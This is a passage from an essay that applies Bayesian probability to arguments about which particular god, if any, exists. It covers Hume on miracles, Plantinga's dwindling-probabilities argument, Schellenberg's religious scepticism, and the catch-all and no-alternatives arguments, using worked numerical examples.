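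Ordinary testimony often supplies factors of this size. Suppose a newspaper that gets 99 percent of lottery results right reports that ticket 417 won, out of 1,000. As with the count of ten fingers, its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 999 numbers, so the report is 98,901 times as probable if 417 won as if any other particular ticket did. The probability that 417 won therefore rises from 0.1 percent to 99 percent. With a million tickets it would still reach 99 percent, because a mistaken report would be proportionally less likely to name 417.

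*The Common-Core/Diversity Dilemma* (Thornhill-Miller and Millican, 2015) gives a real example. In March 2013, newspapers reported a comet between two particular stars. Before the report, a comet in that exact place on that night was far less probable than an ordinary newspaper error. Readers were still right to believe the report, because a newspaper error would hardly ever produce that particular claim.

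Thornhill-Miller and Millican use the case to correct Hume's maxim, in *Of Miracles*, that testimony establishes a miracle only if the testimony's falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. They think the maxim works when a report can be false in only one way, as with a yes-or-no medical test. Otherwise, they say, we should accept a miracle only if a false report of *that particular* miracle is less probable than the miracle itself.

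The correction does more to support the newspaper's report than to support belief in a particular god. Suppose the report that ticket 417 won comes from the man who owns it. He always says so if he wins, and if he loses there is a 1 percent chance that he claims to have won. His claim is only 100 times as likely if 417 won as if it lost, so it raises the probability that 417 won to about 9 percent. He lies no more often than the newspaper errs, but his lies always name the same ticket. Religious testimony is often similar, because Christians who imagined or invented miracles would mostly report Christian ones even if Christianity were false.

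### Gods nobody has imagined

The thousands of possible gods that some critics count include many that nobody has ever worshipped. If a god would want people to know about it, having worshippers is some evidence for it over these others. Such a god would probably have made itself known, so a lack of worshippers counts against it.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible gods of this kind, all equally probable, and at most one is real. A real god has a 90 percent chance of gaining worshippers. People also invent gods, so each unreal god has a 1 percent chance of gaining worshippers. We then find that ten of the 1,000 have worshippers.

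The evidence favors any one of the ten worshipped gods over any one of the other 990 by a Bayes factor of 891. If the worshipped god is real, then a real god gained worshippers and an unreal one did not, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. If the other god is real, then a real god failed to gain worshippers and an unreal one gained them, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The ten worshipped gods now share 90 percent of the family's probability, or 9 percent each.

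This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Islam is no more probable than a religion invented today. But it doesn't favor any of the ten over the others, and on these figures it doesn't raise the probability that at least one god exists. If there were no gods, we would expect people to invent about ten of the thousand, which is how many we found.

The factor also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the unimagined god wants to be known. A worshipped god is only 90 times as probable as an unimagined god that doesn't care about being known, and there may be a great many of those. The second is that people invent gods more or less at random. Hume thought people were prone to see minds like their own behind everything, as they see faces in the moon. If people had an even chance of inventing a powerful father in the sky, whether or not he existed, then the fact that he has worshippers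 would make him only about 18 times as probable as an unimagined god who wanted worship.

Whether a god has any worshippers probably matters much more as evidence than how many it has. Millican (2017) points out in *Defending the Common-Core/Diversity Dilemma* that geography and family determine most people's religion. A billion people who learned a belief from their parents therefore don't provide a billion independent pieces of evidence for it. It would be stronger evidence if people on several continents, with no contact between them, had arrived at the same detailed creed.

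### Rival miracles

Miracles are the traditional way to choose among the gods that people actually worship. Hume argued that the miracles of rival religions cancel out as evidence. In religion, he says, "whatever is different is contrary", so the religions of ancient Rome, Turkey, Siam and China cannot all be well founded. Each claims miracles meant to establish that religion, so a witness to one religion's miracle is a witness against the miracles of all the others. He compares this to a judge hearing two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others swear that he was two hundred leagues away at the time.

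Thornhill-Miller and Millican object that this works only if each miracle proves its religion with certainty. They imagine someone who gives two rival religions 5 percent each and naturalism 90 percent. After seeing an apparent miracle associated with the first religion, he might reasonably give that religion 60 percent, the second 30 percent and naturalism 10 percent. The miracle has made the second religion six times as probable as before, and so made reports of its miracles more credible.

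These figures imply that the event was 108 times as probable on the first religion as on naturalism, and 54 times as probable on the second. If he then sees an equally impressive miracle associated with the second religion, each religion has a probability of just under 50 percent, and naturalism falls to about 0.2 percent. As with the twins and the DNA test, he can be almost sure that one of the two is true without knowing which.

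In Bayesian terms, two miracles count against each other when

P(second miracle | first miracle) < P(second miracle).

The first miracle affects the probability of the second in two ways. It makes naturalism less probable, which raises the probability of the second miracle, and it makes the second religion less probable relative to the first, which lowers that probability. Suppose that miracles never happen on naturalism, that the two religions are in symmetrical positions, and that neither miracle affects the other except through which religion is true. With each religion starting at 5 percent and naturalism at 90 percent, the miracles count against each other only if each is more than about 38 times as probable on its own religion as on the other. But for someone who rules out naturalism and gives each religion 50 percent, they count against each other if each is even slightly more probable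 on its own religion than on the other. Hume's argument is therefore much stronger against a person who is sure that one of the two religions is true than against a person who doubts both.

*Hume, Contrary Miracles, and Religion as We Find It*, a paper forthcoming in *History of Philosophy Quarterly*, defends a more modest version of Hume's argument. The paper grants that worshippers of Athena and Apollo need not dispute each other's miracles, since a miracle by a priest of one god makes the other's miracles easier to believe. The argument applies to religions that reject each other's miracles. Hume's British Protestant readers, for example, held that miracles had ceased by about the year 600 and that later Catholic ones were frauds. They already believed that most reports of religious miracles were false, so they had to explain why the reports they accepted were different.

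Hume made this harder by choosing well-attested cases. He describes cures at the tomb of the Abbé Pâris, who belonged to a Catholic movement called Jansenism. Hume says that witnesses of good standing confirmed the cures before respected judges, and that the Jesuits, who were learned and hostile to the Jansenists, never managed to refute them.

Hume's early critics proposed ways to tell the miracles they accepted from those they rejected. William Adams asked whether the witnesses stood to gain, and George Campbell asked whether anyone had used the miracle to found a religion. Thomas Rutherforth thought Protestants should refute the Catholic miracles one at a time. These proposals are sensible, because a witness who stands to lose by his story resembles the newspaper more than the ticket holder. Judging a miracle by the doctrine it supports is less promising. As Pascal saw, "if doctrine governs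 miracles, then miracles are useless for doctrine."

Even a genuine miracle may not show which god was responsible. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace accepted the cures at Pâris's tomb as genuine, but he was not a Catholic. He believed in spirits, and thought that spirits fond of Catholicism had worked the cures. Thornhill-Miller and Millican make a similar point about Christians who attribute other religions' miracles to evil spirits. If spirits can work miracles, it is hard to see how anyone could rule out that they worked the Christian ones too.

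### What religious experiences share and where they differ

People in many religions have felt the presence of something divine, and many regard this as their best reason to believe. Thornhill-Miller and Millican argue that such experiences face the same problem as miracle reports, which they call the *common-core/diversity dilemma*. Insofar as the experiences and reports point to particular religions, they conflict and so undermine one another. Whatever they have in common supports no particular religion, and the evidence suggests that its immediate cause is natural.

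Those who think religions share a common core cite a good deal of research. Andrew Newberg and colleagues scanned the brains of Franciscan nuns in prayer and Tibetan monks in meditation, and found less activity in both groups in an area that gives us our sense of where our body is. The drug psilocybin can produce experiences that people cannot tell apart from spontaneous religious ones. The historian Gregory Shushan compared beliefs about the afterlife in early Egypt, Mesopotamia, India, China and Mesoamerica, which had little or no known influence on one another. He found the same nine features in all of them, such as leaving one's body, meeting dead relatives and reaching a barrier. These features are also typical of near-death experiences.

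Thornhill-Miller and Millican say that if religious experiences regularly revealed unknown facts that later turned out to be true, a supernatural cause might be the best explanation. The experiences would single out one god only if they also revealed facts that favoured it. Visions of the Virgin Mary among people who had never heard of Christianity would favour the Christian god, because we would have little reason to expect them if a rival god existed instead. A Catholic's vision of Mary is much weaker evidence, because a Catholic who had a vision would be likely to see Mary whatever caused it.

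The two halves of the dilemma are not equally strong. As Thornhill-Miller and Millican themselves say, a natural cause in the brain is compatible with a god who designed brains to work that way. The common core of religious experiences is therefore compatible with some god, but the differences between the experiences are a problem for belief in a particular one. Conflicting experiences cancel out only if they are about equally good evidence for each side.

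Thomas Senor pressed this last point, according to Millican's 2017 reply to his critics. Senor objected that the dilemma assumes religions are roughly comparable, both in the experiences people have and in the beliefs they form from them. Millican answers that the psychological studies support this assumption. They support it for the experiences themselves, but a believer could still argue that her religion interprets them better.

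Senor also suggested that a religious belief can be justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot show that the process is reliable. Millican replies that someone who wondered whether her belief was true would then have to wonder whether the process behind it was reliable. He adds that the amount of disagreement between religions shows that such processes are usually unreliable.

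Charles Taliaferro and Christophe Porot argued that a believer may reject another religion's miracles because that religion teaches other things that are false. Millican does not deny that such a believer could be justified, but argues that she would then think most of the world's miracle reports false and would need to explain how so many false reports arose. The obvious explanation is that people are prone to believe such reports, which casts doubt on those of her own religion too.

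Paul Moser suggested that God could have a purpose for religious diversity and might, for instance, give different people opposite commands about the Sabbath. This is a fair answer for commands, which can differ from person to person without misleading anyone, but it does not help with claims about what God is like. Millican imagines that God, for excellent reasons, divides humanity into ten groups and gives each a revelation that contradicts the other nine. At least 90 percent of people would then have received a false revelation, so nobody could trust a revelation merely because it came from God.

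### Dwindling probabilities

The best-known attempt to get all the way to one particular god starts with arguments that there is a god and then adds historical evidence about Jesus. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that this route cannot give much confidence, because the probability shrinks at every step. Portugal (2012), in *Plantinga and the Bayesian Justification of Beliefs*, lists the steps:

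1. There is a God.
2. God would make some kind of revelation to humankind.
3. Jesus's teachings could sensibly be extended to the central Christian doctrines.
4. Jesus rose from the dead.
5. In raising him, God endorsed his teachings.
6. The extension of his teachings to those doctrines is true.

We give each of the six steps a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the six probabilities together. Plantinga chose figures of around 0.8 or 0.9, which he considered generous, and got 0.35, the same result as six steps of 0.84 each. So someone who finds each step this probable should still think that the six are probably not all true.

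Plantinga acknowledged that multiplying the probabilities gives only a minimum. In his example, there is a 0.9 chance that Paul is at a party, and a 0.9 chance that Eleonore is there if he is, so the chance that she is there is at least 0.81. But she might come without him. If there is an even chance that she comes when he doesn't, we add 0.1 × 0.5, which makes 0.86. Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, says that the Christian doctrines could likewise be true even if one of the steps is false.

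Swinburne also denies that a long chain of inferences must end in a low probability. If we draw 90 widgets at random from a box of 100 and all are red, we can reasonably be 90 percent confident that the last ten are red too. That conclusion is a chain of ten steps, each with a probability of almost 0.99. How fast the probability dwindles depends on how well the steps fit together.

The more serious objection is that Plantinga keeps the evidence the same throughout. Timothy McGrew (2004) began an exchange on the argument with *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* Plantinga (2006) answered in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities*, and McGrew and McGrew (2006) replied in *On the historical argument*. As Lydia McGrew summarizes their case, Plantinga confused a prior with a posterior. The probability of theism before the historical evidence is considered does not limit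 the probability of the resurrection afterward.

Suppose that theism has a prior of 0.5 and that, if there is a god, there is a 2 percent chance that it raised Jesus from the dead. Suppose also that the evidence we have about the empty tomb and the disciples' testimony is a thousand times as probable if he rose as if he did not. These figures are invented.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
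|---|---|---|---|---|
| A god raised Jesus | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 91% |
| There is a god, but it did not raise Jesus | 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.000049 | 4% |
| There is no god | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 5% |

The resurrection ends with a probability of 91 percent, above the 50 percent at which theism started. This does not break the conjunction rule, because the same evidence has raised theism to 95 percent. According to William Lane Craig, writing for Biola University, Plantinga accepted McGrew's analysis and said he had objected only to the way Swinburne first formulated his argument. Swinburne replies that even his first version brought in new historical evidence at each stage.

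The probability still dwindles at any step without new evidence. If someone who is 91 percent sure of the resurrection assigns 0.9 to each of Plantinga's last two steps without further evidence for them, the probability of the doctrines by that route is 0.91 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 74 percent. So evidence that Jesus rose is not automatically equally strong evidence that God is triune.

Portugal also tries to show that the probability rises with each step. He supposes that a sceptic gives the Christian doctrines a probability of 10 percent, and he treats Plantinga's first three steps as successive pieces of evidence, which raise it to 45, 81 and then 91 percent. But the sceptic has not observed that there is a God. Portugal's calculation gives the probability Christianity would have if she learned that there was a God who would reveal himself, which she doubts.

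Thomas Crisp revised Plantinga's argument in 2009 to avoid the confusion. He accepts that historical evidence can raise the probability of a detailed claim above the earlier probability of theism. But if the resurrection requires a god, it can never be more probable than theism on the *same* evidence. Crisp thinks arguments such as fine-tuning leave the probability of theism not much above 50 percent, and that the historical evidence cannot raise it much further because we don't know whether a god would raise Jesus. His final estimate for theism is between 70 and 90 percent, which is too low for anyone to be very sure of the resurrection.

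Lydia McGrew replied to Crisp in 2018 that unexpected evidence can still strongly favour a god. She also objected to his starting point, arguing that we should first ask how much more likely Jesus's friends would be to claim they had talked with him at length if he rose than if he stayed dead. If their claims strongly support the resurrection, they also support theism, and we do not need to estimate what an unspecified god would do.

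Both are partly right. In the invented figures, the evidence is a thousand times as probable if Jesus rose as if he did not, but it favours theism by a factor of only about 21, because most versions of theism do not include a god raising Jesus. Crisp's suggested factor of 2 would follow if a god had only about one chance in a thousand of raising him. The final probability would then be 33 percent for the resurrection and 67 percent for theism. So McGrew is entitled to start with the resurrection, but she still needs a prior for it, which depends on how probable it is that a god would choose this man and this way of making itself known.

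### Stopping at a god without doctrines

A person who doubts that the evidence reaches any one religion can stop earlier. Renz and Bell (2024), in *In defence of natural religion*, recommend believing in a personal source of the world that is distinct from it, and leaving out doctrines such as the Trinity. Their range of views runs from *deism*, on which the creator does not intervene in the world, to *philosophical theism*, on which it cares about the world and may intervene. They offer three reasons:

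- Religious doctrines are risky. If you seem to see a tomato on the table, it is safer to believe that there is a tomato than that a scientist is stimulating your brain. Renz and Bell think that some central doctrines come close to being as extraordinary as the scientist.
- Doctrines bring extra work, because a Christian has to make sense of the Trinity and the incarnation as well as defend the existence of God.
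- We do not form other beliefs this way. We settle questions about embryos or numbers with the best methods available, and Renz and Bell find it odd to rely on tradition and revelation when the question is about God.

They claim only that their own position is better supported, not that religious believers are irrational. The conjunction rule lends some support to the first reason.

The rule does not protect their whole range, though. Deism adds a claim of its own, that the creator never intervenes, which has to share probability with the claim that it sometimes does. Someone who thinks a creator would probably communicate with its creatures could even find Christianity more probable than deism. Renz and Bell also generally take their God to be maximally perfect, infinite, simple and eternal. Dropping the doctrines removes the need to choose between Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but the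 evil god and the playwright are still rivals.

Their third reason underrates testimony. Nobody could work out by philosophy which ticket won a lottery, and we can reasonably learn it from a newspaper. If God is three persons, people might likewise be able to learn that only by being told. But religions have told people different things, so a believer needs some reason to think that her source is more like the newspaper than like a ticket holder who claims to have won.

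Several critics of Thornhill-Miller and Millican doubted that such a bare belief could do for people what a religion does. Millican reports that Janusz Salamon called it "existentially irrelevant". Millican disagrees, and points to Quakers, who share no exclusive creed, and to people in East Asia who combine Buddhist practice with the worship of Shinto gods. They can keep a community and its ceremonies without claiming to know which god, if any, hears them.

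## Whether the argument would refute too much

A creed has more rivals than the bare belief in a god that Renz and Bell recommend, but any detailed claim has many rivals. If someone says that the last train leaves at 22:47, it might instead leave at any of 1,439 other minutes of the day. If the argument against particular gods assumed that having many rivals is enough to make a claim improbable, it would imply that we know almost nothing, and we could dismiss it for that reason.

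### The shape of the earth

On Christian Cadre, Don McIntosh raises this objection against Nearing, who had put the probability of theism below 1/4 by listing three mindless universe generators as alternatives. McIntosh says the same reasoning would show that the earth is probably not a globe, because it could conceivably be a cube, a cylinder or a cone, which would put the probability of a globe below 1/4. He adds that someone who only counted shapes might expect the earth to have a flat side, since three of the four shapes have one.

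Nearing answered that the other three shapes make clear predictions that are false. In a lunar eclipse, for example, the earth always casts a round shadow on the moon, whereas a cube, a cylinder or a cone would often cast one with straight edges. If the four shapes start out equally probable and our observations are a thousand times as probable on the globe as on each of the others, the globe ends at 1,000/1,003, or 99.7 percent. McIntosh concedes in a footnote that the evidence for a globe outweighs all the alternatives together. He was arguing that evidence should count for more than the number of rival hypotheses. Nearing thinks that no evidence could distinguish theism from his generators as it distinguishes the globe from the cube.

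But we can improve the parody with three hypotheses on which the earth is a cube and some mindless process gives us the illusion of a globe. If we assign their likelihoods the way Nearing assigned his, every photograph and eclipse is more probable on these hypotheses than on a real globe, and with equal priors the probability of a globe falls below 1/4. The natural answer is that these hypotheses were tailored to fit our observations, so they deserve tiny priors. Nearing cannot give that answer without also lowering the priors of his universe generators, so his version of the argument does refute too much.

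### Which rivals count

Schellenberg's version does better, because he never gives a rival weight just for being on a list. In *Religious Diversity and Religious Skepticism* he says that the alternatives to a detailed claim will together outweigh it unless we regard each of them as very improbable. In most everyday cases we do, since a reliable timetable leaves almost no probability for the other 1,439 minutes of the day, just as a reliable newspaper left almost none for the other lottery tickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on inductive logic states the general principle that when the evidence makes all the credible alternatives to a hypothesis very unlikely by comparison, the hypothesis is very probably true, however implausible it seemed at first.

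The argument does count against confident opinions where the evidence fails to rule out several serious rivals. Physicists defend several interpretations of quantum mechanics that predict the same observations, and a physicist who is 90 percent sure of one of them is in much the same position as someone who is 90 percent sure of one religion. Many opinions in philosophy and some in history face the same problem. The argument doesn't threaten ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of train times, and it seems reasonable to think that people hold many of these disputed opinions too confidently.

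### Turning the argument on naturalism

Critics of religion also hold views that have rivals. Naturalism is false if any religion is right that there is something beyond the natural world, so its denial is also a long disjunction. A naturalist may answer that naturalism is so obviously true that she can reject every religion at once. Schellenberg points out that a Christian makes the same move when she infers from her own religion that all the others are false. He thinks the average naturalist knows as little about the world's religions as the average believer does. Western naturalists have mostly argued against traditional theism, but not because they studied the other religions and found them weaker.

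This is a good reason for naturalists to be less confident, but naturalism is still a more general claim than any creed. Suppose the possibilities are ten detailed naturalist theories, seven gods, and three kinds of impersonal reality beyond nature, such as the undivided reality of some Hindu scriptures, and each has a probability of 5 percent. The claims people actually argue about then have the following probabilities.

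| Claim | Possibilities it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No god exists | 13 | 65% |
| Naturalism | 10 | 50% |
| Some god exists | 7 | 35% |
| One detailed naturalist theory | 1 | 5% |
| One particular god | 1 | 5% |

A critic who weighs naturalism, at 50 percent probability, against the God of one creed, at 5 percent, is comparing a general hypothesis with a specific one. The critic should compare naturalism with "some god exists", or one naturalist theory with one god. Someone who insists that the universe began exactly as one speculative theory describes, without any god, faces the "which one?" objection as much as any Christian does.

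Most atheists do not claim to know which godless account of the world is right. They can still think that one of them probably is, just as a theist can believe in some god without knowing which.

Schellenberg's own general religious claim is that something beyond the natural world surpasses it in value and matters for the human good. If that claim is true, naturalism is false. So he also accepts that anyone in doubt about naturalism must be in doubt about the general religious claim.

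### What the bridge player knows

Alvin Plantinga thinks a belief can be improbable in one sense and still reasonable. In *A Probabilistic Defeater?* he asks which evidence Schellenberg means when he calls a religion improbable. It cannot be everything the believer believes, because that includes her religion, so the religion's probability given all her beliefs is 1. If Schellenberg means the rest of her beliefs, Plantinga allows that Christianity may be improbable given those, but denies that this matters.

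Plantinga imagines a bridge player who picks up her thirteen cards and finds that she has all the sevens and eights. The chance of such a hand is about 1 in 585,000, yet nobody thinks she should doubt that she has it. He says this is because her belief has its own source of *warrant*, his term for what turns a true belief into knowledge, and that source is her eyesight. He argues that Christian belief might also have its own source of warrant, in which case it would not need support from the believer's other beliefs.

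Plantinga is right that a low prior is no reason to reject a belief. But Bayes's rule by itself explains the bridge player's confidence, just as it explained how a single count can convince us that we have ten fingers.

This works because she would have seen different cards if she had held them. For the analogy to hold, a Christian's conviction that God is triune must depend on the facts in a similar way, so that she would probably lack it if God were a single person. Plantinga can say that the Holy Spirit produces the conviction if Christianity is true. But we also need to know how often people would form the same conviction if Christianity were false, and we can't learn that from an account of what the Holy Spirit does.

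The best-known reply to Plantinga is that followers of other religions say their beliefs come from the same kind of source. If all four bridge players look at their cards and each sincerely announces that she has the ace of spades, at least three of them are mistaken, even though eyesight is normally an excellent guide to cards. Unless a player has a reason to trust her own eyes more than the others', she should be no more than 25 percent sure that she has the ace.

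According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Diversity (Pluralism)*, Plantinga replies that a Christian need not accept that those who disagree with her are as well placed to judge as she is. She may think that God's grace has shown her something it has not yet shown them, and if she is right, she probably is in a better position to judge. Plantinga acknowledges that followers of other religions might be entitled to say the same. The philosopher David Silver answers that believers should give independent evidence that they have this special source of knowledge, or give up their exclusive beliefs.

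William Alston thinks this demand is too strong. He grants that when there is an accepted way to settle a dispute, both sides should use it and be ready to change their minds. The bridge players, for instance, could lay their cards on the table. But nobody has a comparable test for religions, and Alston concludes that a believer does best to "sit tight" with beliefs that have guided her life well. This may be a good reason to go on living by a religion, but it isn't a reason to think the religion more probable, since at most one of the players would have the ace even if they could never show their cards.

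Dormandy, Wiertz and Jonkers take a middle position in *Introduction to Section II*. They think people inside a tradition can notice things outsiders miss, so insiders' experience deserves some weight, but so does evidence anyone can examine, including the fact that every tradition has insiders who find their own evidence compelling. They expect most believers to find it hard to keep the highest degree of confidence, and think how far it should fall will vary from case to case.

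### From "probably false" to "we cannot tell"

Someone who cannot tell whether her source is better than other people's may not know what probability to give her religion. Schellenberg centres his 2013 argument for doubt, which replaced his 1997 argument for improbability, on this kind of ignorance. To know how probable it is that Christianity is false, a Christian would have to estimate the probability of Islam, Judaism, the Hindu teaching that reality is undivided, the Buddhist teaching that there is no substantial self, and much else. Schellenberg says a careful inquirer will admit to having "no clue what these probabilities are". She therefore doesn't know how probable Christianity is either, and should be in doubt about it.

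She could try to learn more, but Schellenberg suggests that a lifetime might not be enough. He mentions Huston Smith, Ninian Smart, John Hick and Thomas Merton, who explored other religions with unusual openness and found it difficult.

This version does not threaten ordinary knowledge, since nobody needs years of study to judge whether a train leaves at 22:46. But "no clue" is a strong claim. A Christian who could not estimate the probability of Hinduism might still have good reason to think that all the other views together have a probability below 40 percent, which would make her own religion more probable than not. Schellenberg needs to show that she cannot justify even a rough limit of this kind.

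Schellenberg argues from deep time that even someone who had mastered every existing religious tradition should remain in doubt, and that the same goes for naturalists. On a generous estimate, human beings have been thinking about the biggest questions for 50,000 years, and life on earth may have another billion years to go, 20,000 times as long. In that time our descendants, or some other species, may have religious ideas far better than any we know, and we have no grounds for treating today's religions as a fair sample of what they will think of.

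Future scientists will also have better ideas than ours, but that is no reason to doubt that the earth is round, because any good theory will have to fit what we have observed of its shape. Our current theories of fundamental physics are much less secure. Schellenberg applies his argument only to questions that are ambitious or controversial enough, and whether there is a god is surely one of them. However, a better idea about the divine might refine, rather than contradict, the claim that there is something beyond nature. Schellenberg has become less pessimistic about that general claim since 1997. He thinks people can have faith in it without believing it, and use it as a framework for inquiry that may take thousands of generations.

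However, the argument shows only that someone may think of a better idea, not how probable it is that such an idea is true. A believer who is 90 percent sure of her religion does not have to rule out unknown rivals, as long as all its rivals, known and unknown, have a combined probability of no more than 10 percent.

### Leaving room for "something else"

The *catch-all* is the last entry in a list of hypotheses and stands for all the hypotheses nobody has thought of. Several leading statisticians argued about it in a discussion published in 1962, and the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces part of that discussion.

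George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to 1 only if we take every possibility into account, and that we can never list every hypothesis. Leonard Savage replied that we can always complete the list by adding "something else", which usually has a very small probability. For example, when we ask for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal, we assume that it has one, though it might turn straight into gas when heated or soften gradually like glass.

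Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny will land heads if "something else" is true. Nobody knows, so we cannot put the catch-all into Bayes's rule as we would any other hypothesis. Dennis Lindley was willing to give the unknown hypotheses a probability of ε, the letter mathematicians use for very small quantities, and work out the rest assuming that one of the listed hypotheses is true. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1, and remarked, "Choice of letter has an emotional significance." Another statistician, E. S. Pearson, suggested that people start out knowing that their results depend on such an assumption but forget this by the time they reach the answer.

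Suppose that a believer gives her religion and naturalism priors of 40 percent each and keeps 20 percent for the catch-all. The evidence has a probability of 0.3 on her religion and 0.1 on naturalism. Her religion then ends up three times as probable as naturalism, whatever the catch-all does. But its actual probability depends on how probable the evidence is on the hypotheses that nobody has thought of:

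| Likelihood of the evidence on the catch-all | Posterior of her religion | Posterior of naturalism | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 15% | 38% |
| 1 | 33% | 11% | 56% |

Nobody can say which row is right, so she may be able to defend the claim that her religion is more probable than naturalism but not the claim that it is probably true.

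The catch-all also means that a new god thought up by a critic need not lower the probability of the believer's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of doctors who discover a new disease that could explain their patients' symptoms. That explanation was previously part of the catch-all, so its probability can come from there. The doctors should lower the probability of their existing diagnoses only if the new disease explains the symptoms better than they had expected an unknown cause to. Likewise, a believer who has already reserved some probability for gods nobody has imagined can give part of it to the critic's new god.

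The size of that share is a separate question. Savage thought the catch-all workable if we can tell ourselves "in good faith" that something else is rather improbable. A chemist can do that for most metals, but it is harder for a believer or a naturalist, because people could spend another billion years thinking about the divine.

### When a long search finds no rival

If people have searched hard for a rival to a theory and found none, that seems to be a reason to keep the probability of the catch-all low. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* that such a failure can support a scientific theory. One of their examples is string theory, a proposed account of fundamental physics that present experiments are far from being able to test.

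They ask how probable it is that a theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Nobody knows how many alternative theories would fit the existing data equally well but make different predictions. The fewer there are, the more probable it is that scientists have already found an adequate theory, and the less surprising it is that they have found no alternative. So failing to find an alternative makes it more probable that there are few, and therefore that the theory is adequate. The proof works even for people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it.

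But scientists may also fail to find alternatives to a theory because the problem is too hard. Suppose there are either no alternatives or ten, with equal probability, and that the theory has a 90 percent chance of being adequate if there are none and a 10 percent chance if there are ten. Before the search, its chance of being adequate is 50 percent. The search is bound to fail if there are no alternatives, but if there are ten, the chance that scientists miss them all depends on how hard the problem is.

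| Difficulty | Chance of missing all ten | Probability of no alternatives after the search fails | Probability that the theory is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 91% | 83% |
| Hard | 90% | 53% | 52% |
| Equally likely to be either | 50% | 67% | 63% |

In the last row, the failed search also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50 to 63 percent. It supports "this problem is too hard for us" exactly as much as it supports the theory. Dawid and his co-authors recognize this difficulty and suggest that scientists look at the record of similar theories. If theories that had no known rivals have usually passed their tests, there were probably few rivals to find.

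Some critics doubt that the argument achieves much. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof cannot persuade anyone who does not already accept that a theory can gain support without direct tests. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, thinks the support is significant only if we implausibly adjust the priors for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors the argument needs are plausible in a successful field of research.

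The no-alternatives argument cannot support a particular religion, because people who look for alternatives to it find plenty. It also could not choose between the ten gods whose existence would make an orderly universe equally probable, because Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger count theories with the same predictions as one theory. They draw conclusions only about whether a theory fits the observations, not whether it is true.

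It is more likely to help Poston, who thinks that only theism, naturalism and axiarchism avoid unexplained limits. If philosophers have looked for a fourth candidate for centuries without success, perhaps there are few to find. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger allow this use in principle, but they point out that philosophical theories have no record of passing or failing tests, so we cannot estimate how strongly the failure counts as evidence. If Schellenberg is right that human beings have barely begun to think about such questions, the search for a fourth candidate is more like the hard problem in the table, where failure raised the probability that there were no alternatives only from 50 to 53 percent.
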